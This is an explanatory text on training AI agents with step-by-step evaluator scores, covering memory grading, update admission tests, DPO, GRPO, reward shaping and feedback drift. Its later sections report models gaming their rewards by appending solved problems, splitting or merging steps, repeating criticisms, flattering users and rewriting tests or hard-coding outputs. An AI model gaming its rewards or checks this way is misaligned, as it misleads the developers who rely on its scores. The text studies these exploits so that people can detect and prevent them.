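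A corrected version of the agent used ordinary code to find suspicious queries without needing the right answers. The code flagged queries that crashed, timed out, returned nothing or gave different results when run twice. It also flagged queries containing names that weren't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied them from another entry. The system then changed the flagged entry's grade from correct to wrong.

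| Agent | First task order | Second task order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Memory with its own grades | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory with corrected grades | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong, compared with 46% of all queries. The checks missed many mistakes, but a check can still help if enough of its flags are right. If correcting a bad entry improves results by $g$ and wrongly downgrading a good one worsens them by $h$, acting on the flags helps overall when the share of correct flags exceeds $h/(g+h)$. This threshold is 50% if $g$ and $h$ are equal, and 75% if $h$ is three times $g$.

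Memory with the agent's own grades still did better than no memory, by 1.6 points or about 25 questions, so inflation reduced the benefit of memory without cancelling it. Asadolahi and colleagues see no contradiction with the gains from ReasoningBank, and they expect self-graded memory to help where work that looks right usually is right. Correcting the grades added another 2.9 points, or about 44 questions. This gain was statistically significant in both task orders, but it was 3.9 points in one and 1.9 in the other. The result is modest and comes from a preprint by one research group.

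The experiment is good evidence that the grades matter, since the two agents with memory differed only in the stored grades. The evidence for the feedback model is weaker because the researchers took the model's inputs from the same run they compared it with. The model's coupling of 0.38 comes from this test, in which the agent made mistakes on 32% of questions when all the retrieved entries were sound and on 61% when all of them were wrong but trusted. With the measured values, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memory will be wrong, which is close to the actual figure of 42%. The version without feedback predicts 28%.

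The coupling may also overstate how much bad entries mislead the agent. Similar questions tend to be hard for the same reasons, so an agent that failed on the retrieved questions might well fail on the new one even without reading the retrieved entries. The researchers checked for this by dividing the questions into three levels of difficulty, and the coupling held within each level. However, when they recalculated the coupling without running the agent again, it rose from 0.38 for the closest four entries to 0.44 for the closest eight. The agent had read only the closest four, so the other four can't have misled it. Part of the coupling therefore probably comes from the questions themselves. If only half of the coupling is causal, the wrong share in the earlier example settles at 27% instead of 33%.

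### Testing an update before admitting it

A developer can test each change to an agent's memory before accepting it, instead of repairing the memory later. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* with an agent that repairs short programs. The tasks came from nine families, each with its own kind of repair. In each of 12 rounds, the agent tried four tasks, and an editor model read the results and proposed a new instruction of up to 360 characters. One instruction, for counting values in a range, was to include both ends.

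The agent then tackled other tasks with the old instruction and again with the new one. To be admitted, the new instruction had to do better on tests that neither the agent nor the editor had seen. It also had to avoid doing noticeably worse on visible tests, on tasks from earlier rounds, and on checks of how a program's outputs relate to each other. (A sorting program, for instance, should give the same output if someone shuffles its input.)

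Using several tests helps only if they miss different harmful updates. Three tests that each let through 20% of harmful updates would together let through 0.8% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they all missed the same ones. In this experiment, the hidden tests alone would have led to the same decision every time.

When all tasks shared one memory, updates made the agent worse even though they had to pass this strict test. Across eight sequences of 12 rounds, the agent averaged 0.713 on separate test tasks with tested updates and 0.775 with no updates. It admitted one instruction per sequence, always in the first round, and six of the eight lowered its next score. The instruction raised performance on the task family it came from by 0.40 but lowered it on another by 0.46. The admission test couldn't detect that drop because the agent hadn't yet seen any other family. Using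 the same instructions only for the family they came from raised the average to 0.816.

The refund agent could have the same problem. The rule "Always ask for a photograph before refunding" works well for broken lamps and would pass a test on damage claims, but customers whose parcels never arrived have nothing to photograph.

The agent's own judgement was a poor test for admitting updates. When it compared its programs under the old and new instructions and kept the instruction it thought did better, it averaged 0.736, and about half of the updates it admitted were harmful.

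Cheng and colleagues then ran 27 sequences with the families in different orders. An update counts as harmful here if it lowered the next test score:

| Memory | Rule for admitting updates | Average score | Harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | None admitted | 0.793 | None |
| Shared | Must pass all the tests | 0.785 | 6 of 12 |
| Shared | Must do better on visible tests | 0.744 | 71 of 151 |
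| Shared | Everything admitted | 0.696 | 168 of 324 |
| Separate for each family | Must pass all the tests | 0.848 | 0 of 63 |
| Separate for each family | Must do better on visible tests | 0.884 | 11 of 287 |
| Separate for each family | Everything admitted | 0.871 | 24 of 321 |

In the shared memory, stricter tests gave better results. With separate memories, the strictest test prevented all observed harm but also rejected many useful updates, so the looser rules scored higher on average. A team repairing low-risk programs might prefer the looser test on visible examples. For an agent that pays out money, a rule that never visibly makes things worse is probably worth a slightly lower average score. But zero harmful updates in 27 sequences is still compatible with harm in up to about one sequence in eight.

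The separate memories also relied on the benchmark telling the agent which family each task belonged to, information most agents won't have. When a small program had to work this out, the average fell from 0.848 to 0.810, and eight of 46 updates were harmful. Using the wrong family's instruction was worse than using the original one. The benefit also depends on how much the agent has left to learn. With GPT-OSS-120B, which averaged 0.909 without any updates, only two updates passed the strict test across all 27 sequences. The average with separate memories was 0.914, too small a difference to call an improvement.

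## Tuning the model's weights on step scores

A change to the model's weights takes up no space in the prompt, unlike a memory entry or an instruction, and it can teach behaviour that is hard to write as a rule. Developers can train on step scores by keeping only the best runs, comparing better and worse steps, or using reinforcement learning. Each of these methods pushes the model harder than the one before to earn high scores, whether or not the scores are justified.

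### Keeping the best runs

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 refund runs and has an evaluator score every step. It keeps the 100 runs with the highest minimum step score and trains the model to reproduce them. Liu and colleagues describe evaluators used this way as quality filters, which can reject whole solutions or single steps. Developers can repeat the process with the newly trained model.

Filtering limits how much one round can change the model. If the shop keeps a tenth of the runs, any kind of run can be at most ten times as common among the training examples as it was among all the runs. If 1% of runs contain a flaw that the evaluator mistakes for excellent work, those runs can make up at most 10% of the examples after one round, but they could make up all of the examples after a second.

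The method also makes no use of the 900 rejected runs, and it trains the model to copy every step of an accepted run, including any bad step that the evaluator missed.

Fine-tuning on selected examples can still work very well, especially when they come from a stronger model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model, neither of which used step scores. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME contest after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples from the much larger R1, but only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

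### Pairs of better and worse steps

Training on pairs also uses the bad examples. The refund agent drafts two versions of its third step, one that asks for a photograph ($a^+$) and one that accepts the customer's claim ($a^-$). The evaluator prefers the first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model $\pi$ to reduce this loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

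Here $h$ is the run so far, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how much weight a departure from the copy has in the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.645 if the probability of asking rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the probability of accepting falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

The loss depends only on which step scored higher. A pair scored 0.81 and 0.80 therefore counts as much as one scored 0.95 and 0.10, though the first difference may be noise. A developer can require a minimum gap between the scores, as Choudhury did when training an evaluator on pairs.

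Comparing single steps requires two continuations of the same history, but separate runs soon diverge. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) instead builds its preference data from complete mathematical solutions and uses a score for every step in its version of the DPO loss.

### How four runs become an update

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new runs during training, so it can find high-scoring behaviour that was absent from the original data. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others:

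$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the group's mean and standard deviation replace a second network that would have to be trained to predict the expected reward.

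Here are four attempts at the lamp request, each with three steps. The outcome reward is 1 if the shop's database shows a refund.

| Run | What the agent does | Outcome reward | Outcome advantage | Step scores | Step advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the policy, asks for a photograph, pays when it arrives | 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | +3, +2, +1 |
| B | Reads the policy, accepts the claim, pays | 1 | +1 | 1, 0, 0 | −1, −2, −1 |
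| C | Reads the policy, assumes the customer is lying, refuses | 0 | −1 | 1, 0, 0 | −1, −2, −1 |
| D | Guesses the policy, asks for a photograph, closes the ticket before it arrives | 0 | −1 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, −1 |

With outcome rewards, training strengthens every step of run B as much as every step of run A. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes this as a limitation of GRPO, which can't easily distinguish responses with the same final result. If all four runs had ended in a refund, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

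*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for step scores. A program normalises the scores of all steps in the group together. Six of the 12 scores here are 1 and six are 0, so each 1 becomes +1 and each 0 becomes −1. Each step's advantage is the sum of its own normalised score and those of all later steps in the run. Accepting the claim in run B gets −1 for itself and −1 for the payment that follows, so training now makes acceptance less likely.

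GRPO also limits how much the model can gain from a single batch. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Rahman and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. With this value, if a token has a positive advantage and starts at a probability of 0.25, raising its probability above 0.30 brings no further gain. A separate penalty usually discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

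The step advantages in the table are still crude. Reading the policy was right in run B, but it gets −1 because bad steps followed. Over the whole group, reading the policy gets +3, −1 and −1, so training favours it on balance. Larger groups make this averaging more reliable, and DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question. Rahman and colleagues point out the deeper problem that steps from different runs are not directly comparable. The normalisation puts reading a policy and paying a customer on the same scale, even if one is much harder to get right.

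### Long runs and the weakest step

Adding up step rewards can favour long runs. If sound steps score about 0.9, a ten-step run gets twice the total reward of a five-step run, even if the extra steps achieve nothing. Subtracting the group's average score reduces this effect, but extra steps that score above average still raise a run's total.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with something close to the minimum. Their method, PURE, reweights the step scores before the training program adds them up:

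$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With a small $T$, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. The table shows this weighting for the five refund scores used earlier to compare combination rules, with $T = 0.1$ as in their experiments. A step's return is the total from that step to the end of the run.

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
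| Looks up the order | 0.98 | 3.73 | 0.32 |
| Reads the policy | 0.95 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accepts the claim | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.31 |
| Issues the refund | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.03 |
| Reports success | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Adding five more harmless steps at the start, each scoring 0.95, would raise the run's summed return from 3.73 to 8.48 but leave PURE's return at 0.32. With PURE, the steps before the fault share its low return because they led up to it, and later steps have almost no influence.

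Cheng and colleagues tested this on mathematics, with an evaluator trained on PRM800K. When a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on summed step rewards, its performance collapsed after 25 training steps. By step 80 its average accuracy was about 30%, well below the 39.5% it started with. Versions trained with PURE did much better. The table shows average accuracy over five tests:

| Starting model | Before training | Step rewards only | Known answers only | Step rewards, plus answers for a tenth of the problems |
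|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

Training on step rewards alone worked about as well as training on known answers, and on a standard set of problems it reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two did best, but its 53.3% average depends heavily on one contest, AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. Without that contest, the combination averages 46.0% and step rewards alone 45.4%. On the other two models, the combination still leads by about 2.5 points without it. All these figures come from the best version saved during training, so they don't show what happens when a model trains for too long.

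### Extra rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a developer can add rewards at every step without changing which behaviour is best. Their method is called potential-based shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

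The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and is 1 in this example. Let the potential be the estimated chance of success, and set it to 0 once a run is over. A careful refund run and a careless one then look like this:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (end) | Total extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful run: potential | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | |
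| Careful run: extra reward | | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.05 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| Careless run: potential | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | |
| Careless run: extra reward | | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.70 |

The intermediate potentials cancel, so each run's step scores sum to minus the starting potential, or −0.70. If the careful run also earns 1 for its outcome and the careless one 0, their totals are 0.30 and −0.70. The difference is still 1, but the careless agent gets its biggest penalty at the step where it went wrong.

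The guarantee holds even if the potentials are badly wrong, although wrong potentials can slow learning. It requires every extra reward to be a difference in one function of the state, and that function must have the same value at the end of every run. Most learned evaluators don't meet this requirement because they score each step separately. Their scores don't cancel, so a run with five sound steps earns more than a run with three.

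An evaluator that estimates the chance of success can meet the requirement if the developer uses its estimate as the potential, rewards each step only for the difference in potential, and sets the final potential to zero. If the developer instead keeps the evaluator's score for the final state, a run that ends with a persuasive false report keeps the extra reward. The differences also fail to cancel over the run if different versions of the evaluator score the states before and after a step.

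*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) instead adds each step's difference in potential directly to the outcome advantage, so a later fall does not reduce the credit for an earlier rise. Suppose an impressive but empty remark raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.9, and the next step brings it back to 0.5. Under Ng, Harada and Russell's method, the two changes cancel over the whole run, but here the remark keeps its +0.4. This makes credit more precise when the potentials are accurate, but it rewards the wrong steps when they aren't.

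### A small agent against GPT-4o

Choudhury's February 2025 method for training agents is called AgentPRM, like Xi and colleagues' later evaluator. Each round of its training loop has three stages:

1. The agent plays 10,000 household games in ALFWorld and repeats many of them. Whenever several runs took the same action in the same situation, a program averages their results. This average is the action's target value.
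2. An evaluator learns to predict the target values.
3. The agent drafts different replies to situations from the logged games, the evaluator ranks them, and the agent trains on the resulting pairs. A penalty keeps it close to the previous round's agent, whose runs trained the evaluator.

The agent and the evaluator each had 3 billion parameters. On 134 unfamiliar games, the results were:

| Agent | Games won | Average number of actions |
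|---|---|---|
| 3B agent after ordinary fine-tuning | 64.9% | 14.9 |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 14.0 |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 12.6 |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 12.7 |
| After round 3, choosing the best of 16 replies each turn | 91.0% | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.7% | 20.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 76.1% | 19.0 |

The small agent won 118 games and GPT-4o won 88, a large difference even with so few games. But GPT-4o received only instructions, while the small agent had trained on thousands of similar games and already matched GPT-4o before the first round. The comparison is good evidence that a small specialised agent can beat a much larger general one, though both large models are now old. It does not separate the benefit of step scores from the benefit of practice.

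Choudhury's other experiments suggest that the choice of practice situations matters a great deal. With the same evaluator, the agent reached 82% in the first round, instead of 73.9%, when half of its practice situations came from an expert's games. It reached 84% when its prompt encouraged it to try different strategies.

An evaluator can also learn from expert games without knowing whether the agent's own games succeeded. Choudhury trained one to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. After two rounds, the agent won 86.6% of the games, compared with 63.4% for an agent that only imitated the same expert games. This method could suit a shop with good records of refunds handled by people.

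Choudhury also tried a form of reward shaping with an existing agent that won 65% of its games. In the usual loop with 10,000 games, noise in the evaluator made success fall from 64% to 32% before it recovered. When progress measured for the existing agent made up half of each training target, success rose steadily to 82%. However, the progress estimates used 70,000 games, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee also doesn't apply, because Choudhury replaced part of the original target instead of adding to it.

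### Four reward formulas

Rahman and colleagues used the evaluator from *ScalePRM* to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They tested four formulas for turning the evaluator's step scores and its verdict on the whole solution into weight updates.

Suppose an evaluator marks every step of the four refund runs as in the earlier table, but its verdict on each run matches the outcome reward, so it wrongly passes run B. The table shows what happens to run B's three steps (reading the policy, accepting the claim and paying) under each formula. The last column gives the mathematics model's average accuracy on three tests.

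| Formula | How it works | Updates to run B's steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The reward is 1 if the solution passes and 0 otherwise | +1, +1, +1 | 41.1% |
| Step-augmented | 0.6 × the verdict + 0.4 × the share of steps marked correct | +0.62, +0.62, +0.62 | Lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | Applies a positive update only to correct steps and a negative one only to incorrect steps | +1, 0, 0 | 44.0% |
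| Global step reward | 0.8 × the verdict's advantage + 0.2 × the step's advantage | +0.6, +0.4, +0.6 | 41.2% |

Selective advantage is the only formula that doesn't strengthen the decision to accept the claim, though it doesn't discourage that decision either. In run C, which fails, it would penalise the second and third steps but not the first, which is sound.

The main experiment used the simplest formula, the verdict alone, and had the evaluator write a rationale for each mark. The model trained on the evaluator's rewards averaged 47.4% over six math tests, while a model trained with known answers averaged 43.9%. Both started from a model that scored 34.5%. The model trained on the evaluator's rewards scored higher on all six tests, although its lead on the two AIME tests, with 30 problems each, was a single problem.

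Surprisingly, training on the evaluator's guesses about correctness worked better than training on checks against the correct answers, possibly because the evaluator rejects some solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A check of the answer would reward those solutions. The evaluator's rationales seem to matter more than its marks for each step. On the three tests in the table, training on the verdicts of an evaluator that wrote rationales gave 41.1%, compared with 34.0% for one that marked the steps without giving reasons and 33.5% for one that gave only a verdict.

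The result for selective advantage is less certain. The individual test scores behind the verdict-only model's 47.4% give it an average of 45.1% on those same three tests, which is higher than selective advantage's 44.0%. Selective advantage's lead of about three points therefore holds only within that one comparison. Formulas that used the step marks also needed extra safeguards, because models learned to get more reward by changing how many steps they wrote.

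### DeepSeek's case against step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A model that supplies rewards inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computation and complicates the whole process.

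DeepSeek found step evaluators useful for ranking answers and guiding searches, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It reported this in one paragraph, without numbers, and cautioned that its own failure didn't mean the approach couldn't work.

The success of outcome rewards was probably more persuasive. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), interest in step rewards declined after strong results like this. In a review of later work, Liu and colleagues still find that the advantage of step evaluators is less clear in reinforcement learning than in choosing between answers, and that outcome rewards sometimes do better.

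Steps are easier to define for agents, since each action marks a natural boundary. *DeepTool* (2026) scores only the action, not the reasoning before it. The reward depends on how closely the action's text matches a reference, but similar text can have very different effects. If the reference requests order 1042, a request for order 1043 may match 93% of its characters and still open the wrong customer's order. A valid action that differs from the reference would also receive a lower reward.

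Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, avoid dividing the text into steps at all. A judge model decides whether a response meets a criterion, such as giving safe medical advice. The method then uses the judge's gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the verdict. If $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ inside the judge, and $z$ is the verdict, the token's contribution and reward are

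$$b_t = \big(\nabla_{e_t} \ln p(z)\big)^{\top} e_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}\; r$$

where $r$ is the reward for the whole response and $\tau$ controls how evenly the tokens share it. The token rewards always add up to $r$, so padding can't increase the total.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. On a set of research questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 after this training and 65.9 after ordinary GRPO with one reward per response. Another language model assigned these scores, so the gain may partly reflect what language models tend to score highly. The method also can't correct a wrong verdict. If the judge approves the refund run because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable, the tokens in that explanation will probably get the largest share of the reward.

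DeepSeek's objection about judging steps is now somewhat weaker in mathematics, because Rahman and colleagues' evaluator needed neither human labels nor known answers. It remains strong for most agent tasks, where evaluators still miss many faults.

One response is to judge reasoning partly by its effects. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train one model, the planner, to write reasoning that a second, frozen model uses to produce the answer or program. An evaluator gives the reasoning a quality score $q$ between 0 and 1. The researchers also measure the uplift $u$, which is the second model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. The planner's reward is

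$$0.5 \times \text{result} + 0.5 \times q \times u$$

A plan's quality score adds to the reward only if the plan raises the success rate. Suppose a plan has a quality score of 0.8 and raises the success rate from 40% to 70%. If the current attempt succeeds, the reward is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. If a plan scores 0.9 but lowers the success rate from 40% to 20%, and the attempt fails, the reward is −0.09.

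Han and colleagues compared this with training on results alone. The table shows average accuracy over four code tests and four mathematics tests:

| Model | Code, results only | Code, full reward | Mathematics, results only | Mathematics, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

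The gains are mostly small but appear in every comparison. They are evidence for rewarding useful reasoning, but not for scoring single steps, because the quality score covers the whole plan. The comparison also combines the quality score and the uplift, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The method still depends on how the developer defines success. Because $q$ is never negative, a low quality score can shrink a plan's reward but can't make it a penalty. If the shop counts every refund as a success, a plan that skips the photograph can raise the success rate and receive a positive reward.

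DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking has held up best. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that used only step rewards. PURE delayed it from training step 25 to step 270 but did not prevent it. Training was stable in the main experiment that also used known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems. These results suggest that the warning applies mainly to learned rewards used alone for a long time.

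DeepSeek did train R1 on scores from learned reward models for general requests with no checkable answer, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Choudhury instead retrained the evaluator every round. Under Cheng and colleagues' approach, a shop that trained its agent on 8,000 past refund requests would need to determine the right decision for about 800 of them, including whether the customer had shown the damage.

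## Feedback drift: how scores and quality come apart

Developers who train an agent on an evaluator's scores can end up with an agent that scores better every round and works worse. If $\bar s_k$ is the agent's average score in round $k$ and $\bar q_k$ is the average true quality of its work, the gap between them is

$$g_k = \bar s_k - \bar q_k$$

Feedback drift means that this gap grows from round to round.

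### Noise, bias and drift

An evaluator can be inaccurate without drifting. Suppose its scores for single runs are typically off by 0.2 in either direction, at random. Over 1,000 runs the errors nearly cancel, and the average is off by only about 0.006. If the evaluator instead had a constant bias and scored every run 0.1 too high, the refund shop would overestimate its agent in every round but still measure the agent's improvement correctly. If the evaluator drifts, the measured improvement is wrong too.

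Random errors no longer cancel out when a program picks the step with the highest score. If 16 candidate steps are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.18 too high on average. This inflation stays about the same from round to round if the errors are random. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the agent can learn the pattern. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model according to coin tosses, and its accuracy stayed at its starting level of about 29.7% because there was no pattern to learn.

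The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true objective and the score the "proxy gap". For any particular output, this gap stays the same as long as the evaluator and the objective do. But the average gap can still grow if the agent learns to produce more of the outputs that the evaluator overrates.

### Four sources of drift

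- **The agent learns what earns high scores.** Suppose the evaluator tends to approve refund steps that contain the words "evidence reviewed". Training makes the phrase more common, whether or not there was any evidence.
- **The agent's steps become unfamiliar to the evaluator.** The agent might start asking customers for a short video instead of a photograph. If the evaluator's training data contained no videos, its scores for these steps may be too high or too low.
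- **The evaluator changes.** After an update, a run that used to score 0.3 might score 0.7.
- **The standard behind the labels changes.** Raters may revise their criteria as they see more runs, or the shop may decide to accept a courier's report as proof. Older labels then reflect a standard that no longer applies.

Exploits often involve unfamiliar steps. According to the survey, strong training pressure pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features can dominate the scores of those outputs.

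### Scores that rise while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) describes how this problem usually develops. As a model trains against a learned score, the score keeps rising, while true quality rises to a peak and then falls. Training past the peak is called overoptimisation.

An invented example shows why a developer can't find the peak by watching the score. Let $d$ be the distance that training has moved the agent from its starting point:

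$$\text{score} = 10d, \qquad \text{quality} = 10d - d^2$$

At $d = 1$, the score is 10 and quality is 9, so the evaluator looks accurate. The score keeps rising at the same rate, but quality peaks at 25 when $d = 5$ and the score is 50, then falls back to zero at $d = 10$, when the score is 100.

Step rewards can lead to the same result. Choudhury's household agent, for example, won fewer games the longer it trained against one fixed step evaluator, although its scores kept rising.

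Performance can peak early or late, depending on how the model can exploit the score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B against learned scores for whole responses in three settings. Where the model could raise its score by agreeing with users, score and performance rose together for a long time before diverging. Where longer answers scored higher, performance peaked early and then declined. Score and performance diverged most sharply in programming, where the model could cheat by writing the expected outputs into its code or changing the tests.

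In programming, Beigi and colleagues describe performance falling below that of the model before training. Yet their final results show the trained model solving 37.1% of problems on tests it hadn't seen, up from 31.6%. The two results may use different measures or come from different points in training. In the first setting, the problem appeared late, so a team that audited only its first few rounds could have missed it.

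### Appending, splitting and merging

Rahman and colleagues found three ways in which their mathematics model exploited an evaluator that reads solutions step by step.

The first was to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that the model could solve. The evaluator judged the added problem and gave full marks. With evaluators that scored each reasoning step, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition problems fell almost to zero. With an evaluator that gave only a final verdict, training looked normal until about training step 400 and then collapsed. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward to solutions with more than one final answer or with any text after the final answer.

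The model also learned to split its work into more steps under the step-augmented formula, which adds 0.4 times the share of correct steps to 0.6 times the verdict. A solution with 4 correct steps out of 5 gets $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ from the first term. If the model splits the 4 correct steps into 19 and leaves the incorrect step unchanged, 19 of 20 steps are correct and the first term rises to 0.38.

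GRPO, the training method Rahman and colleagues used, rescales the differences between attempts at the same problem, so even a gain of 0.06 can have a large effect. Suppose four attempts all fail, two with 4 of 5 correct steps and two with 19 of 20. The rewards are 0.32, 0.32, 0.38 and 0.38, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The advantages are therefore −1 for the short attempts and +1 for the long ones, the same as if only the long ones had solved the problem. In their experiment, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several steps.

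Splitting also weakened selective advantage, the formula that gives no positive update to incorrect steps. The evaluator had trouble with very long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect, so the formula had few steps to filter out.

Merging steps is the opposite exploit. The global step reward divides the mark for each step by the number of steps. If two solutions contain the same correct work, one in five steps and the other in one, each of the five steps gets 0.2 and the single step gets 1. After the program normalises all six rewards together, each of the five becomes −0.45 and the single one +2.24. For each step, the formula then adds up the values from that step to the end of the solution, which gives the first of the five steps −2.24. The five-step solution therefore scores lower than the same solution in one step, and the model learned to put everything into one step,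 after which a step score could no longer show where a mistake was.

Models exploited selective advantage and the global step reward in versions that did not penalize the number of steps. Splitting an agent's run at each action leaves less room for such exploits, but an agent could still raise its share of correct steps by looking up the same order several times.

### Repeated criticisms

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exploit during the training of a judge model. The judge wrote criticisms of two responses and chose the one it judged better. If it chose correctly, it earned an extra process reward when its criticisms matched a human rater's.

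At first the researchers measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made, and the judge learned to write far too many criticisms. If a person makes 4 points, a judge that makes 20 and happens to cover all 4 has a recall of 1, while a judge that makes 4 points, 3 of them matching, has a recall of 0.75. F1 also takes into account the share of the judge's points that match, so it gives the long list 0.33 and the short one 0.75.

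F1 worked for longer, but late in training the judge began repeating the same criticism. Its responses became very long and its process reward rose, while its reward for choosing the better response fell. Presumably each repetition counted as another match. After noticing the problem, Wang and colleagues told the model that compared the criticisms to check for repetition first, which closes only that loophole.

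### Freezing or updating the evaluator

A frozen evaluator applies the same standard in every round, which makes the rounds easier to compare, but it becomes less accurate as the agent changes. Wang and colleagues had human criticisms for only part of their data, so they trained a second evaluator to predict the process reward for the rest. A frozen version started out about as accurate as an updated one, but its accuracy declined as the judge trained, while the updated version stayed accurate.

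The updates worked because they relied on human criticisms, which came from outside the two models. At each training step, the researchers compared the judge's newest criticisms with the human ones and updated the evaluator on the results before using it on data without human criticisms. The full method increased training time by 26% for a judge with 7 billion parameters and by 17% for one with 32 billion.

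*RL Tango* (2025) trains a mathematics model and its evaluator together. According to Rahman and colleagues, the method still requires known correct answers. These help keep the evaluator from approving wrong final answers, but they protect much less against bad reasoning steps. Both models could learn to accept a step containing "2 days in a day" as long as the final answer was right.

The global step reward that led to merged steps comes from *RL Tango*. Rahman and colleagues consider the exploit a hidden weakness of that method, but they found it using their own frozen evaluator. *RL Tango* reports 82.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, which shows no sign of a collapse.

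Updating is most dangerous when the evaluator depends only on the model it is supposed to judge. Rahman and colleagues tested an extreme version by treating the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct and rewarding agreement with it. For a while this worked about as well as rewarding known answers, but after 150 training steps performance collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. They also tested Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for being certain. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed after 150 steps as the model became confidently wrong.

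A simple model gives a rough idea of how much trusted data might help. Suppose the agent's new exploits raise the evaluator's leniency, the chance that it approves wrong work, by 5 percentage points each round. Developers then retrain the evaluator on labels of which a share $w$ comes from people and the rest from the evaluator's own verdicts. If the human labels remove leniency in proportion to their share, then

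$$\ell_{k+1} = (1-w)(\ell_k + 0.05)$$

With no human labels, leniency rises by 5 percentage points every round. It settles at 45% if people supply a tenth of the labels, at 20% if they supply a fifth, and at 5% if they supply half. Real retraining will be less regular, but a small share of human labels may slow the drift without keeping leniency low.

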